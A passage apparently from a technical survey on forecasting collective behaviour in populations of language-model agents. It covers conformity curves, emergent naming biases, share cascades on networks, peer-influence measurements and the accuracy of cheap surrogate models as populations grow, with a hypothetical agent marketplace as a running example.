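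The marketplace has agents from several providers, so the forecast needs more than one response curve. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) handles a mixed group by giving each type of agent its own parameters and averaging the responses. For example, if half the agents have β = 0.8, half have β = 1.5, and none has a leaning, the fixed point is a split of about 77 to 23, with 70% of the first half and 83% of the second choosing the majority option. The first half could not sustain a majority without the second.

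Okawa tested the idea on small debates among agents running GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek. Parameters fitted only to groups whose agents all ran the same model closely predicted the outcomes of mixed groups, which reached a weaker consensus. The fits used how groups changed between rounds, so the result supports the averaging step but doesn't test whether querying an isolated agent would have worked as well.

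### Does the pull of the majority weaken in larger groups?

In the 2024 experiments behind *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, β fell as the group grew for most models. If β eventually falls below 1, large groups can't sustain a majority. Unanimity requires a higher β, of roughly ½ ln *N*, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Below that value, the usual random variation is too small to carry the group from its fixed point to complete agreement. A group of 50 with β = 1.5 would therefore stay near a split of 93% to 7% for a very long time. By this criterion, the largest group that could readily reach unanimity had about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo.

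Newer measurements suggest that only some models show the decline. De Marzo and colleagues varied the group size from 20 to 500 for three more recent models and found that β stayed the same or rose slightly, while the leaning tended to weaken. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) repeated the measurement with the 2024 prompt. GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 again followed the majority less closely in larger groups, but Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek showed no decline.

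The two studies disagree about why β declines. The 2024 paper attributes the decline to the social nature of the prompt and concludes that poor counting can't explain it. In its control task, models had to name the most frequent letter in a sequence. GPT-3.5 Turbo was among the worst at following a majority of agents, but it was right for 80% of nearly balanced sequences of 501 letters, slightly better than GPT-4o. Itkin instead attributes the decline to the difficulty of reading a long list, because the decline vanished when GPT-4o's prompt also included the number of agents supporting each opinion.

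But Itkin also found no decline when GPT-4o only had to say which opinion was more common. That result fits the 2024 control better than it fits a simple reading problem. A plausible explanation for both findings is that GPT-4o can identify the majority in a long list when asked for it, but does so less reliably when it has to choose an opinion for itself. Either way, how a platform displays the group can change β. If the marketplace shows its agents a total such as "2,600 agents use contract A", a modeller should query them with that total rather than a list of 4,000 names.

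### Agents that meet in pairs and remember

Often no agent sees the whole group. In the word-choosing experiments by Flint and colleagues, agents meet in pairs, and each names a word without knowing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent remembers its last five meetings, including both words and the payoffs. The prompt does not mention a larger population, so any agreement across the group has to come from these pairwise meetings.

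An agent's response now depends on the contents of its memory instead of on *m*. With two words and up to five remembered meetings, there are 1,365 possible memories. Flint and colleagues wrote a prompt for each one and recorded the probability that the model assigned to answering with each word. This gives the same information as repeating each query many times. The resulting table replaces the fitted curve and lists the probability *q* of choosing the first word for every memory.

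For a version with three remembered meetings, the researchers checked 64 of the table's entries against 1,000 generated answers each. Four entries differed significantly at the 5% level, though chance alone would produce about three. Simulations based on the tables also closely matched groups of actual language models in the three cases the researchers compared.

The mean-field version tracks the fraction *x*_*k* of agents that have each memory *k*:

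d*x*_*k*/d*t* = −*x*_*k* + Σ_*i* Σ_*j* *x*_*i* *x*_*j* *P*_*k*(*i*, *j*).

The first term counts agents that lose memory *k* because they have a new meeting, and the double sum counts agents that gain it. An agent with memory *i* meets an agent with memory *j* in a fraction *x*_*i* *x*_*j* of meetings, and *P*_*k*(*i*, *j*) is the probability that the first agent then has memory *k*, which comes from the table. For example, if the two agents choose the first word with probabilities 0.7 and 0.4, both choose it with probability 0.28, and the first agent adds a successful meeting to its memory.

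In almost all cases, the fixed points are states of complete consensus, in which every agent remembers only one of the words and keeps repeating it. The equation also shows whether a consensus is stable, meaning the group returns to it after a few agents deviate.

### How group size changes a bias

A slight preference in each agent can make the outcome nearly certain in a large group. For example, agents with β = 2 and *h* = 0.05 choose A 55% of the time when the group is evenly split. The mean-field equation predicts that a group starting from an even split will always move towards A. In a simulation with a finite number of agents, this happens in about 63% of groups of 10, 84% of groups of 100, and over 99.9% of groups of 1,000. The mean-field prediction is therefore wrong for more than a third of the groups of 10.

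Random choices partly cancel out in a large group. If *N* agents choose by coin toss, the balance of opinion typically differs from zero by about 1/√*N*, which is 0.32 for 10 agents and 0.03 for 1,000. The push from the agents' leaning is the same at every group size. In a small group, a few chance choices can outweigh the leaning and create a majority for B, which the agents then follow.

Flint and colleagues simulated groups of GPT-4o agents choosing between the words "White" and "African". A single agent with an empty memory had no preference. As the group grew, the share of runs that settled on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and then 100%. Consensus on either word was stable in the mean-field equation, but a large population that started with empty memories always moved towards "African". Small populations could settle on "White" by chance.

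The group size at which the outcome becomes certain varies, from two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall" to around 10,000 for the Qwen model with "Black" and "White". A modeller therefore can't choose a standard size above which the mean-field prediction is safe. Below the threshold, the forecast should be a probability for each outcome, estimated from many simulated runs.

A group can also reduce a bias if its agents tend to avoid the majority. In Okawa's fits, the GPT models showed negative conformity on a task about gender stereotypes. Suppose an agent chooses A 65% of the time when the group is evenly split, and its response follows tanh(0.3 − 0.5*m*). As A becomes more common, each agent becomes less likely to choose it, and the group settles at about 60% choosing A. De Marzo and colleagues found that *h* weakens as groups grow, which also reduces bias, although a strong pull towards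 the majority can still amplify what remains.

The two-parameter curve cannot produce a reversal, because when β is positive and the group starts from an even split, it always predicts movement towards the option that the agents favour. In the experiments by Flint and colleagues, an agent's preference can change once it has a history. Llama agents with empty memories prefer "straight" to "gay", but they respond differently after a mixture of successes and failures. In the mean-field equation, consensus on "straight" is unstable and consensus on "gay" is stable, so a large population ends up with the word that its agents initially disfavoured. In the smallest groups, a few early choices can fill every agent's memory before the group reverses, which is why the reversal appears only with six or more agents.

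Large groups sometimes fail to agree. For "less" and "more", neither consensus was stable for Llama, and large populations kept using both words. The published version of the study also includes tests of agents that gave short reasons for their choices. Bias still emerged in groups of neutral agents and grew with group size, but the researchers have not yet established whether reversal occurs when agents give reasons.

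## Which features of an agent's surroundings must be measured?

A single response curve can describe a whole group when every agent sees all the others, as in De Marzo and colleagues' experiments. But on most platforms agents follow different numbers of accounts, so the same event looks different to each of them. Baumann and Starnini tested how much this matters by simulating how political posts spread through networks of 1,000 agents.

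A few randomly chosen agents, the *seeds*, start by sharing a post. Each time another of an agent's contacts shares it, the agent receives a prompt with the new count, such as 3 out of 10, and answers yes or no to sharing it. An agent that says yes remains a sharer, and one that says no is asked again when the next contact shares. This process, called a *cascade*, ends when no new agents share the post, and its size is the fraction of agents that have shared it.

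The researchers used three kinds of network. Two were random, with an average of two contacts per agent in one and five in the other. The third had an average of about six, but 71% of its agents had only three to five contacts, while a few hubs had more than a hundred.

### A response with two inputs

The response function *f*(*m*, *k*) gives the probability that an agent with *k* contacts shares the post when *m* of them have shared it. The fraction *m*/*k* alone doesn't determine this probability, as the earlier comparison of 2 sharers out of 10 with 20 out of 100 showed.

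The number of contacts who have shared a post doesn't alone determine whether an agent will share it. For the post "Migration must be limited", an agent with three to five contacts becomes more likely than not to share once about two of them have, while an agent with 20 contacts needs about six.

A post's content affects whether an agent shares it mainly when the agent has few contacts. If one of two contacts has shared it, the agent shares a post supporting gun ownership every time, but a post about stopping migration only 4% of the time. With 20 contacts, the agent reaches an even chance of sharing at a similar point for all four posts in the study, when 28% to 34% of its contacts have shared.

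### From the response to the cascade

Because an agent gets a new chance with each new sharer, the probability that it has shared by the time *m* contacts have done so is

*F*(*m*, *k*) = 1 − (1 − *f*(1, *k*)) × (1 − *f*(2, *k*)) × … × (1 − *f*(*m*, *k*)).

For example, suppose an agent's chance of saying yes is 10% after the first sharer, 30% after the second and 60% after the third. The chance that it says no all three times is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4, or about 25%, so the chance that it has shared by then is about 75%.

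The mean-field calculation then looks for a fixed point. Let *q* be the probability that a randomly chosen link leads to an agent that has shared, and let *s* be the fraction of agents that are seeds. The fixed point satisfies

*q* = *s* + (1 − *s*) Σ_*k* *w*_*k* *A*(*k*, *q*),

where *w*_*k* is the share of links that lead to an agent with *k* contacts. *A*(*k*, *q*) is the probability that such an agent shares if each of its other contacts has shared with probability *q*, and it comes from averaging *F* over the possible numbers of sharers. The modeller starts from *q* = 0 and recalculates the right-hand side until *q* stops changing. Well-connected agents count for more in this sum than their numbers suggest, because more links lead to them.

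The *tipping seed* is the smallest fraction of seeds for which the cascade reaches half the agents. The calculation gives these values:

| Post | Random network, 2 contacts on average | Random network, 5 contacts on average | Network with hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migration must be limited | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| Migration must be stopped | Not reached with 30% seeds | 21.1% | 13.3% |
| The police should be defunded | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
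| Everybody should have the right to own a gun | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |

The gun post needs very few seeds on the sparsest network because one sharer is often enough to persuade an agent with two or three contacts. Early in the cascade, each new sharer persuades an average of 0.79 further agents to share on its own, compared with 0.03 to 0.33 for the other posts. If this average were above 1, even a tiny seed would spread through the network.

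Baumann and Starnini compared these forecasts with full simulations in which the language model answered every prompt. The forecasts closely matched the cascades' sizes and tipping points, although two of the posts spread slightly earlier than predicted.

### Forecasts that ignore the number of contacts

To see what happens when the number of contacts is left out, Baumann and Starnini averaged the measured curves over all the numbers that occurred in each network. This left a single curve that depended only on the fraction of contacts that had shared.

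On the network with hubs, the forecast from the averaged curve was badly wrong, predicting that seeding 1% of agents or fewer would tip the network, when the calculation with the full response gave 4% to 13%. The agents had 147 different contact counts, and the average gave each count the same weight, regardless of how many agents had it. Agents with ten or more contacts therefore supplied 94% of the weight, although they made up only 11% of the population. These agents are persuaded when a smaller fraction of their contacts share, so the averaged curve made the typical agent far too easy to persuade.

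Weighting the average reduces the error but doesn't remove it. Across the twelve combinations of post and network, predictions of the cascade's final size based on the plain average were off by a mean of 14 percentage points. Weighting each curve by the number of agents it describes reduced this error to 9 points, and weighting by the number of links that lead to those agents reduced it to just under 8. For the gun post on the sparsest network, the plain average erred in the opposite direction. It gave a 45% chance of sharing when one of three contacts had shared, but the measured chance was 82%, so it failed to predict a cascade that reached most of the network.

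Testing an agent in one large group gave even worse results. Baumann and Starnini applied the response of an agent with 155 contacts to every agent. Every post spread widely from the smallest seed they tried, 0.5% of agents, when they matched the fraction of sharers, but almost nothing spread when they matched the number. Both versions failed even on networks where all agents had the same small number of contacts.

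### Why the shape of the network does not reveal the error

It would be convenient to use the averaged curve and then correct the forecast with a factor calculated from the network. Baumann and Starnini show that this doesn't work. To a first approximation, the error in the final size is

Δ = Σ_*m*,*k* *W*(*m*, *k*) × δ*F*(*m*, *k*).

Here δ*F* is the gap between the full and averaged versions of *F* for an agent with *m* sharers among *k* contacts. The weight *W* is large for situations that many agents encounter during the cascade, and for those where one agent's decision affects many others. The network influences *W*, but finding the gaps requires measuring the agent. Two posts with gaps of the same overall size can produce very different errors if one has its gaps in situations that rarely occur. On the random network with five contacts on average, sharing decisions for three posts depended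 almost equally on the number of contacts, yet the errors were 4, 7 and 11 percentage points.

Unequal numbers of contacts are a warning sign of this error. The error is zero when all agents have the same number of contacts, because there are no differences to average over. The researchers started with a network in which everyone had seven contacts, then moved links to make the numbers more unequal while keeping the average at seven. The error rose to between 17 and 30 points, depending on the post.

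Errors also have larger effects near the tipping point. If each extra sharer leads to 0.5 further sharers on average, a small error in the response has twice its direct effect, because 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. If each leads to 0.9 further sharers, the error has ten times its direct effect. The approximation fails when one version of the cascade spreads across the network and the other doesn't, and a modeller must then solve the full equation for both.

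Measuring the full response takes many queries, because the number of combinations grows with the square of the largest number of contacts. If a marketplace might grow until its agents see twice as many others, measuring their responses would take about four times as many queries, which would have to be run before any agent had been in that situation. Interpolating between measured points would take fewer queries, but Baumann and Starnini leave open whether the responses are regular enough for that.

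### One neighbour or a group

Testing an agent with a single neighbour takes far fewer queries. For agents that express opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, the test measures the *coupling gain*, which is the slope of the agent's new opinion on the neighbour's stated opinion. If raising the neighbour's opinion from 40 to 60 raises the agent's answer from 50 to 56, the gain is 6/20, or 0.3. Measured gains for five frontier models, from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families, were between 0.15 and 0.43.

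These gains wrongly predicted which models' groups would converge most. DeepSeek had the highest gain, but its six-agent groups stayed divided in written discussions, while groups of Claude and GPT agents converged. In a test that matched the discussions, with several neighbours and written opinions, the group's pull on an agent was weaker for DeepSeek than for the other four models. Across sixteen models, the strength of this pull correlated at −0.70 with the disagreement left at the end, so groups whose members were pulled more strongly tended to end closer together.

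Llama 3.1 70B followed a single neighbour's opinion but responded slightly negatively to a group. This is evidence against rules that add up the influence of each neighbour. Under such a rule, if one neighbour draws an agent towards its opinion, several neighbours with that opinion should do so too. The evidence is weak, though, because the group test changed the form of the opinions as well as the number of neighbours. The groups also had only six to ten members and ran for only a few rounds.

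The argument also assumes that greater agreement among neighbours never makes an agent less likely to adopt their view. Nøhr Laustsen, Haahr Petersen and colleagues found in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026) that a peer's opinion had the opposite of its intended effect in about 7% to 15% of cases, depending on the task, and in more than 40% for some combinations of models.

A cleaner experiment, *Same Contacts, Different Rooms* (Gu, Cao and Zhu, 2026), changed the size of meetings while keeping constant how often each pair of agents met. Groups of six agents debated 14 topics. Each agent started with a fixed position, read the arguments of everyone in its meeting, and then gave its support for the motion. Merging three-person meetings into five-person ones typically changed the group's overall support by 4.4 percentage points. It also moved support towards the initial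 majority in all six language models tested, by 1.7 points on average. Rearranging who met in the three-person meetings changed support by 2.6 points, in no consistent direction. A record of how often each pair met would be identical in all these cases.

Gu and colleagues also measured how much each peer, on its own, influenced an agent. For five of the six models, adding up these influences predicted the effect of larger meetings worse than assuming no effect. The sums were too large because four peers had only 1.16 to 1.28 times the influence of two.

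Averaging influences before converting them into probabilities introduces another error. Suppose an agent attends two meetings, and its log-odds of supporting the motion are 0 in one and 4 in the other. Its probabilities of support are 50% and 98%, which average 74%. Averaging the log-odds first gives 2, which corresponds to 88%. Gu and colleagues prove that this error is at most about 0.048 times the variance of the log-odds across an agent's meetings. For three of their models, the average variance was below 1, so the error could be no more than about 4 points and a simple contact count would lose little accuracy. For the other three, the average variance was between 7 and 14, so the error could be large.

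These results cover a single response by small open models, and the schedule with larger meetings had fewer meetings in total. They still support the narrower conclusion that a group's influence on an agent can't be predicted by adding up the influence measured with one peer.

Additive rules can still work when a modeller fits them to groups. In *Physics of Agents*, each neighbour adds to a total social pressure, and the fitted model predicted behaviour on types of network not used in the fitting. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) found that discussions among DeepSeek V3 or Qwen2.5 agents closely followed a classical rule in which each agent takes a weighted average of its own and others' opinions, but this kind of model fitted Mistral Large agents poorly. The setting in which the modeller measures the weights may therefore matter more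 than whether the rule is additive.

### What the agent sees and remembers

The way a platform displays information can change how agents respond to it. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), agents chose four songs from a list of 48 titles, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Later agents saw how many recommendations each song had received, with the songs listed either in random order or with the most recommended first. In 12 of 13 language models, sorting the list moved the recommendations further from those of agents that saw no counts. Part of this effect could come from the prompt, which also told agents how the list was ordered. In the marketplace, a test that lists offers at random would probably mismeasure the agents' response if the real site puts popular offers at the top.

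A display can also misrepresent the population. De Marzo and colleagues point out that agents respond to the balance of opinion they observe, which may differ from the balance in the whole population. If a tenth of the agents write half the posts, a modeller who enters their 10% share of the population into the response function will underestimate their influence.

The content of a message matters too. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compared messages from a disagreeing peer that contained only its answer with messages that contained only its reasoning. The answer shifted the log-odds of adopting the peer's answer by 0.59, and the reasoning shifted them by 1.31. An agent that starts undecided would therefore adopt the peer's answer about 64% of the time after seeing the answer and 79% after seeing the reasoning. A test that shows agents only votes or counts would miss much of the influence in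 a discussion.

Influence also depends on which agents are involved. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which agents adopted wrong answers more often from peers with a similar identity. Agents in those experiments also conformed less when one peer disagreed with an otherwise unanimous majority, even if that peer gave a different wrong answer. In the experiments by Nøhr Laustsen and colleagues, the outcome varied more with the model receiving an opinion than with the model expressing it. A modeller with a limited budget for a mixed population should therefore measure how each model responds to opinions before testing every pairing.

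An agent may show a preference only after it has some memory of earlier interactions. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied agents that met in pairs and tried to choose the same name. With two names to choose from, agents had no clear preference at their first meeting, but in every case tested a bias appeared by the third. After one sequence of two failed meetings, an agent chose the name "M" with probability 85%. After the same sequence with the names "M" and "Q" swapped, it chose "Q" with probability only 45%. This difference was enough to lead groups towards one of the names, but testing agents with empty memories would not reveal it.

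It isn't always necessary to measure agents' responses separately for each network. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) reused one set of measured responses on several networks. This was reasonable because their agents saw only their last five meetings and never learned how many contacts they had. The network still affected some outcomes by changing which memories agents acquired, although their response to a given memory stayed the same. For example, GPT-4o agents almost always settled on "tall" when anyone could meet anyone, but usually on "short" when each agent had four fixed contacts.

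### Does the same prompt produce the same behaviour?

Baumann and Starnini argue that single-agent measurements can predict the behaviour of a whole population if they record every variable to which the agent responds. This holds almost by design in their experiment, where agents' situations differ only in the post and the two numbers *m* and *k*. The close match between forecast and simulation confirms that the calculation works, but it is only weak evidence that the method would work for agents with more complex surroundings.

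The match also wasn't perfect. On both random networks, the simulated cascades for the post about defunding the police were closer to the forecast from the averaged curve than to the forecast from the full response. The full response still gives better forecasts overall, but this case shows that small discrepancies can matter even under ideal conditions.

For a deployed agent, the claim holds only if the test reproduces everything the agent sees, including the exact text the platform displays. Nobody can measure the agent's response to every possible prompt, so the modeller has to decide what to ignore.

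Baumann and Starnini suggest adding detail in steps. The modeller starts with one response for all agents, then measures one for each persona, then lets the response depend on an agent's history, comparing the forecast with a full simulation each time. Once the forecast matches the simulation, the modeller can stop adding detail for that outcome. An operator with complete logs could also replay real prompts and change one feature at a time. In the marketplace, it might keep the prices fixed and change the order of the offers, or remove the record of an agent's last purchase. If the agent's choices change, that feature belongs in the model.

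## How accurate is a simplified agent as the population grows?

Running a language model for every decision of every agent becomes expensive as the population grows. If 4,000 marketplace agents each make 100 decisions, one run takes 400,000 model calls, and the modeller needs many runs to see the range of outcomes. Surrogates avoid most of this cost. Itkin, who repeated the majority-following measurements described earlier, fits surrogates with two to twelve parameters to a few hundred or a few thousand answers from a language model. One set of 3,000 answers cost 44 cents. Very large simulations use the same idea. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) describes a platform that trains small models to imitate a language model's routine decisions.

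A surrogate uses only the inputs the modeller chose. If those are the price and the agent's stock, the surrogate can't react to a seller's message. More data can't make up for a missing input. In one of Itkin's tests, surrogates with fewer than four inputs stayed too inaccurate no matter how many answers were used to fit them, while one to two thousand answers were enough for surrogates with four.

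A milder simplification keeps the language model but removes the interactions between particular agents. In *MF-LLM* (Mi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a system built to reproduce human reactions to news, each simulated person reads a written summary of what the population has done so far.

### Simplifying before or after the simulation

A modeller who only wants to know the population's average bid can simulate every agent and then take the average, or take the average first and simulate only that. Itkin's criterion for a good simplification is that both methods give the same result. The predictions below concern the gap between the two results and assume that the modeller has measured the agents' response correctly.

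The gap is small when every agent sees the same population-wide signal. Let *x*_*i* be agent *i*'s bid and *g* the average bid, which all agents can see. Suppose that each agent's next bid is

*x*_*i*(*t*+1) = *a* *x*_*i*(*t*) + *f*(*g*(*t*)) + ξ_*i*(*t*).

The first term carries over part of the old bid, *f*(*g*) is the reaction to the average, and ξ_*i* is random noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Averaging over all agents gives

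*g*(*t*+1) = *a* *g*(*t*) + *f*(*g*(*t*)) + average noise.

Because every agent reacts to the same *g*, averaging leaves *f*(*g*) unchanged, whatever the shape of *f*. The two routes differ only by the average noise, which is typically σ/√*N* in size. If σ is $10, a forecast of the next average bid is typically off by about 16 cents with 4,000 agents and 11 cents with 8,000.

This result applies to a single round and requires the agents' noise to be independent. Over many rounds, a small chance difference can decide which of two stable states a population reaches. The error in measuring *f* also doesn't shrink as the simulated population grows. If the modeller measured the response with 200 queries, this error can exceed the random variation in the choices of any population larger than 200.

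### Communities and neighbours

The prediction changes if the agents are divided into communities that each see a different signal, such as regional versions of the marketplace with different recommended offers. All agents in a community then deviate from the forecast in the same direction, so adding members doesn't cancel the deviation. With *B* communities, the typical error is about √(2*v*/(π*B*)), where *v* is the variance of the communities' responses around the forecast. If those responses have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the error is about 3.6 points with five communities and 0.9 points with 80. Doubling the number of agents in the same five communities leaves the error at 3.6 points. A surrogate that tracks a separate signal for each community removes most of this error.

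If agents see only their neighbours, the average leaves out who is connected to whom. The error may level off or grow with the population, depending on how the network changes. Itkin first checked this on simulated epidemics, where the correct answer is known. Tracking only the average worked well when everyone could infect everyone, less well when each individual had the same small number of contacts, and failed near the outbreak threshold on networks with hubs.

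Records of language-model agents give weaker support. *Physics of Agents* studied discussions in groups of 32 agents, which exchanged messages with friendly and unfriendly neighbours. In a companion study, Itkin used these discussions to compare surrogates with different inputs. Adding the neighbours' opinions to the population average improved forecasts of the average opinion on new questions, but only by the equivalent of 1.6 percentage points of support. When the networks were also new, the improvement was uncertain.

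A realistic input can make a group forecast worse. On political questions and new networks, the surrogate for Llama agents that used neighbours' opinions was off by about 27 points, compared with 21 for one that used only the population average and 9 for one whose agents ignored each other. The neighbour-based surrogate was still the best of the three at predicting individual agents' next moves. Itkin picked out this case as a clear reversal, so it isn't typical.

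### Memory

Two agents that see the same current signal may act differently if one remembers past rounds. Itkin measured this by giving DeepSeek controlled interaction histories and asking for its updated attitude. The attitude moved 27% of the way towards the current message. Earlier messages together had 47% as much weight as the current one, and nearly all of that came from the last few rounds. A surrogate with a short memory would therefore be enough here.

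Tracking every possible memory, as Flint and colleagues did, can make the mean-field approximation accurate again for large populations. But the number of possible memories grows very quickly with the length of memory. If their agents remembered ten meetings instead of five, the number would rise from 1,365 to about 1.4 million.

It is less clear whether memory improves a simple surrogate's forecasts. In the companion study, adding two past rounds improved the prediction of individual agents in 15 of 16 settings but had no clear effect on the group forecasts. In a later test on 24 new statements, adding the past rounds reduced the surrogate's squared error by 12% for one of two models, Qwen, once the surrogate had seen the first three rounds of the discussion.

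A much simpler rule had less than a tenth of the squared error of a neighbour-based surrogate adjusted to the same three rounds. The rule used only two probabilities, both estimated from those rounds: how often agents that agreed with the statement kept agreeing, and how often agents that disagreed switched to agreeing.

### The error from a curved response

Even if agents interact only through the population average, an error can remain when each agent sees a slightly different version of that average. Suppose an agent buys 20% of the time without a discount, 80% of the time with a 10% discount, and 90% of the time with a 20% discount. If half the agents see no discount and half see 20%, on average 55% buy. A surrogate that uses the average discount of 10% predicts 80%, which is 25 percentage points too high whether there are 100 agents or 8,000. If the buying rate rose in a straight line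 with the discount, 55% would buy at a 10% discount and there would be no error.

Mathematicians call this effect Jensen's inequality. When the signals agents see vary around the true value *g* with a small standard deviation τ, the error is about ½*f*″(*g*)τ², where *f*″ measures the curvature of the response. A modeller who knows which signals the agents saw can avoid the error by calculating the response to each signal and averaging the results.

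The surrogate's total error therefore has a random part, which shrinks as agents are added, and a fixed bias *m*. If *v* is the variance of one agent's response due to its own signal, the random part is about √(*v*/*N*). The two parts are equal when

*N*\* = *v*/*m*².

Well beyond this size, adding agents hardly reduces the error. Itkin calculated *N*\* for two decisions that DeepSeek made as a household in a simulated economy, how much to spend and how much to work. The spending response was almost a straight line, and its *N*\* was about 25,000. The work response levelled off sharply, which gave an *N*\* of about 29. If the marketplace grew from 4,000 to 8,000 agents, the surrogate's error would fall by about a quarter with the spending response and stay the same with the work response.

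These values are rough. Itkin got about 140 for the work response when instead estimating *N*\* from the point where the simulated error levelled off.

### Tests of the predictions

Itkin tested the predictions by feeding simulated households three kinds of signal: the same signal for every household, a signal with a separate random error for each household, and a signal with an error shared within each community. All five predictions for the spending response held, but two of the five for the work response failed. With separate errors for each household, the error in the work response should have shrunk as the population grew, but it stayed at 0.018 from 100 to 3,200 agents. With errors shared within communities, increasing the number of communities from five to 80 should have reduced the error in the work response by a factor of 4, but reduced it by a factor of only 1.93.

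Curvature explains both failures. The bias formula gives 0.018, and including this bias lowers the predicted reduction from 4 to about 2.0. Itkin worked this out after seeing the results, but without fitting any new parameters.

Itkin then repeated the test with 13 sets of answers from models made by five companies. In 12 of them, the error vanished with a shared signal, remained with community signals, and fell when the surrogate tracked each community. The exception was GPT-4o mini, for which tracking communities helped less than predicted. Individual errors averaged out for some models but not others, depending on how curved their responses were.

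The classification also had to account for eight published simulations built on language models. Four of them are close to the shared-signal case:

- In EconAgent, the simulated economy from which the household decisions came, the published correlation between unemployment and inflation is −0.62. Surrogates fitted to DeepSeek's answers gave −0.73 or −0.66 when the prompt asked the model to reason, but −0.43 or +0.04 when it did not. (Itkin set aside EconAgent's other main correlation, which appears even when households choose at random.)
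- In an epidemic simulation, agents decide whether to stay at home after hearing how many people are infected. The surrogate reproduced the flattened epidemic curve and the repeated waves.
- In LLMTraveler, commuters choose routes using their past travel times. The surrogate's average travel time was 4.7% above the theoretical equilibrium, within the 10% margin that the original reported for most models.
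- The majority-following experiments in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* were the fourth. The same S-shaped response fitted newer models.

Two simulations include both shared and local influences on agents. OASIS, a simulated social network, can show everyone the same list of popular posts or give each community its own feed. The surrogate's error almost vanished with the common list, but with separate feeds it fell only as the number of communities rose. In AgentTorch, an epidemic model with a million agents, people respond to general news but catch the disease from their contacts. Tracking the average worked for predicting decisions to isolate but overestimated the epidemic's peak.

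In the last two systems, AgentSociety and Smallville, agents interact locally and have long memories. AgentSociety produces opposing camps whose opinions cancel out in the average, so a surrogate that tracks only the average captures none of the polarisation. The error grew with the population when each agent's number of contacts grew too, but levelled off when that number stayed fixed. In Smallville, a simulated town of 25 agents, 13 heard about a party by word of mouth. The surrogate predicted 11.4 if each agent was assumed to have about six acquaintances, and from 7 to 19 if the assumed number ranged from four to ten. Itkin did not have the town's real network, so the closeness of 11.4 to 13 is weak evidence that the surrogate is accurate.

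Itkin's attempt to reproduce TwinMarket, a simulated stock market, failed for a different reason. The surrogate traders followed trends and copied their peers, as the language models did, but the market did not produce the extreme price changes that TwinMarket reports. These appeared only when Itkin increased the effect of each trade on the price. The market sets that effect, so questioning the agents could not have measured it.

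### The critical group size as a limit of perception

Itkin attributes the decline of β in some models to the difficulty of reading long lists. A majority can persist at any group size if β is above 1, so a group can become too large to sustain one only if β falls below 1 as the group grows. If Itkin's explanation is right, β measures how well an agent can detect a weak majority in a list of opinions, and the critical group size reflects a limit on that ability.

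In Itkin's measurements, agents always followed a majority of 75 to 25, however long the list, but some models became less likely to follow weaker majorities as the list grew. An agent that judged the ratio perfectly would not show this decline, because 550 to 450 is the same ratio as 55 to 45. A high β in small groups does not prevent the decline. GPT-4o's β fell from about 7, while DeepSeek's stayed at 1.9. Itkin estimates that groups of GPT-4o agents lose the ability to sustain a majority at about 900 members, and groups of GPT-4 Turbo or Llama 3.3 agents at about 1,600.

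These sizes are not comparable with the original critical group sizes, which concern unanimity. The β needed for unanimity rises with group size, so a group can become too large to reach unanimity even if its members' perception never gets worse. With DeepSeek's β of 1.9, the limit is about 45 agents, and larger groups would settle at a split of roughly 97 to 3. Worsening perception may explain why majorities disappear in large groups, but it isn't needed to explain why large groups fall short of complete agreement.

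### Does the error really fall with more agents?

Itkin is the only author of this work, and most of the answers came from DeepSeek models. The targets are simulations, so a successful match does not show that a surrogate can stand in for deployed agents. Itkin proves the results for the simplest cases but describes the general split of the error into interaction, memory and curvature terms as a heuristic. Itkin also wrote down many predictions in advance but added them to the public code together with the results, so outsiders can't check which came first.

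In the companion study, error did not fall consistently across groups of 16, 32, 64 and 128 agents. This is not strong evidence against the 1/√*N* prediction, because the discussions lasted only three rounds and the surrogates had the same small amount of training data at every size. In nine of the 23 combinations of model and question, all the agents' responses in the training data were identical, so the data could not show which inputs mattered.

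Some evidence also suggests that populations do not always respond smoothly. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested the common assumption that a population's misbehaviour changes gradually with the strength of an incentive, and found that this was not true of any of the populations. In earlier experiments with smaller models, the population either reached its maximum response within the range tested or did not respond at all. The curvature error can be large when a response levels off abruptly.

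A modeller can instead measure the error while the simulation runs. *APS* (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that queries the language model for a set of representative agents in each round and uses their answers to estimate those of similar agents. The method also queries the model for unusual agents, since an average of their neighbours' answers would be least reliable for them. It then queries the model for a random sample of the remaining agents to check their estimated answers. If 60% of simulated agents choose an option and the check shows that this is 4 points too high, the method reports 56%.

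In a simulation of ten million agents over eight rounds, this method took about 210,000 calls, compared with 80 million for querying every agent each round. The correction applies only to the reported totals, so agents that received a wrong answer keep it, and it can affect what they and their neighbours do in the next round.

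## Can a model be fitted from records of ordinary interaction?

An operator that cannot query its users' agents may still have a log of what each agent saw and did. In the marketplace, for example, every deal can leave a record of who took part and whether they used contract A or B. The log covers ordinary days, but the operator may want to forecast something that has not happened yet, such as the arrival of a fleet of *committed agents*, which always take the same action whatever the others do. Here, they would always choose contract A.

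*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) makes forecasts of this kind for groups of 12 to 48 agents and then runs the experiments to check them.

### Twelve agents judging one alert

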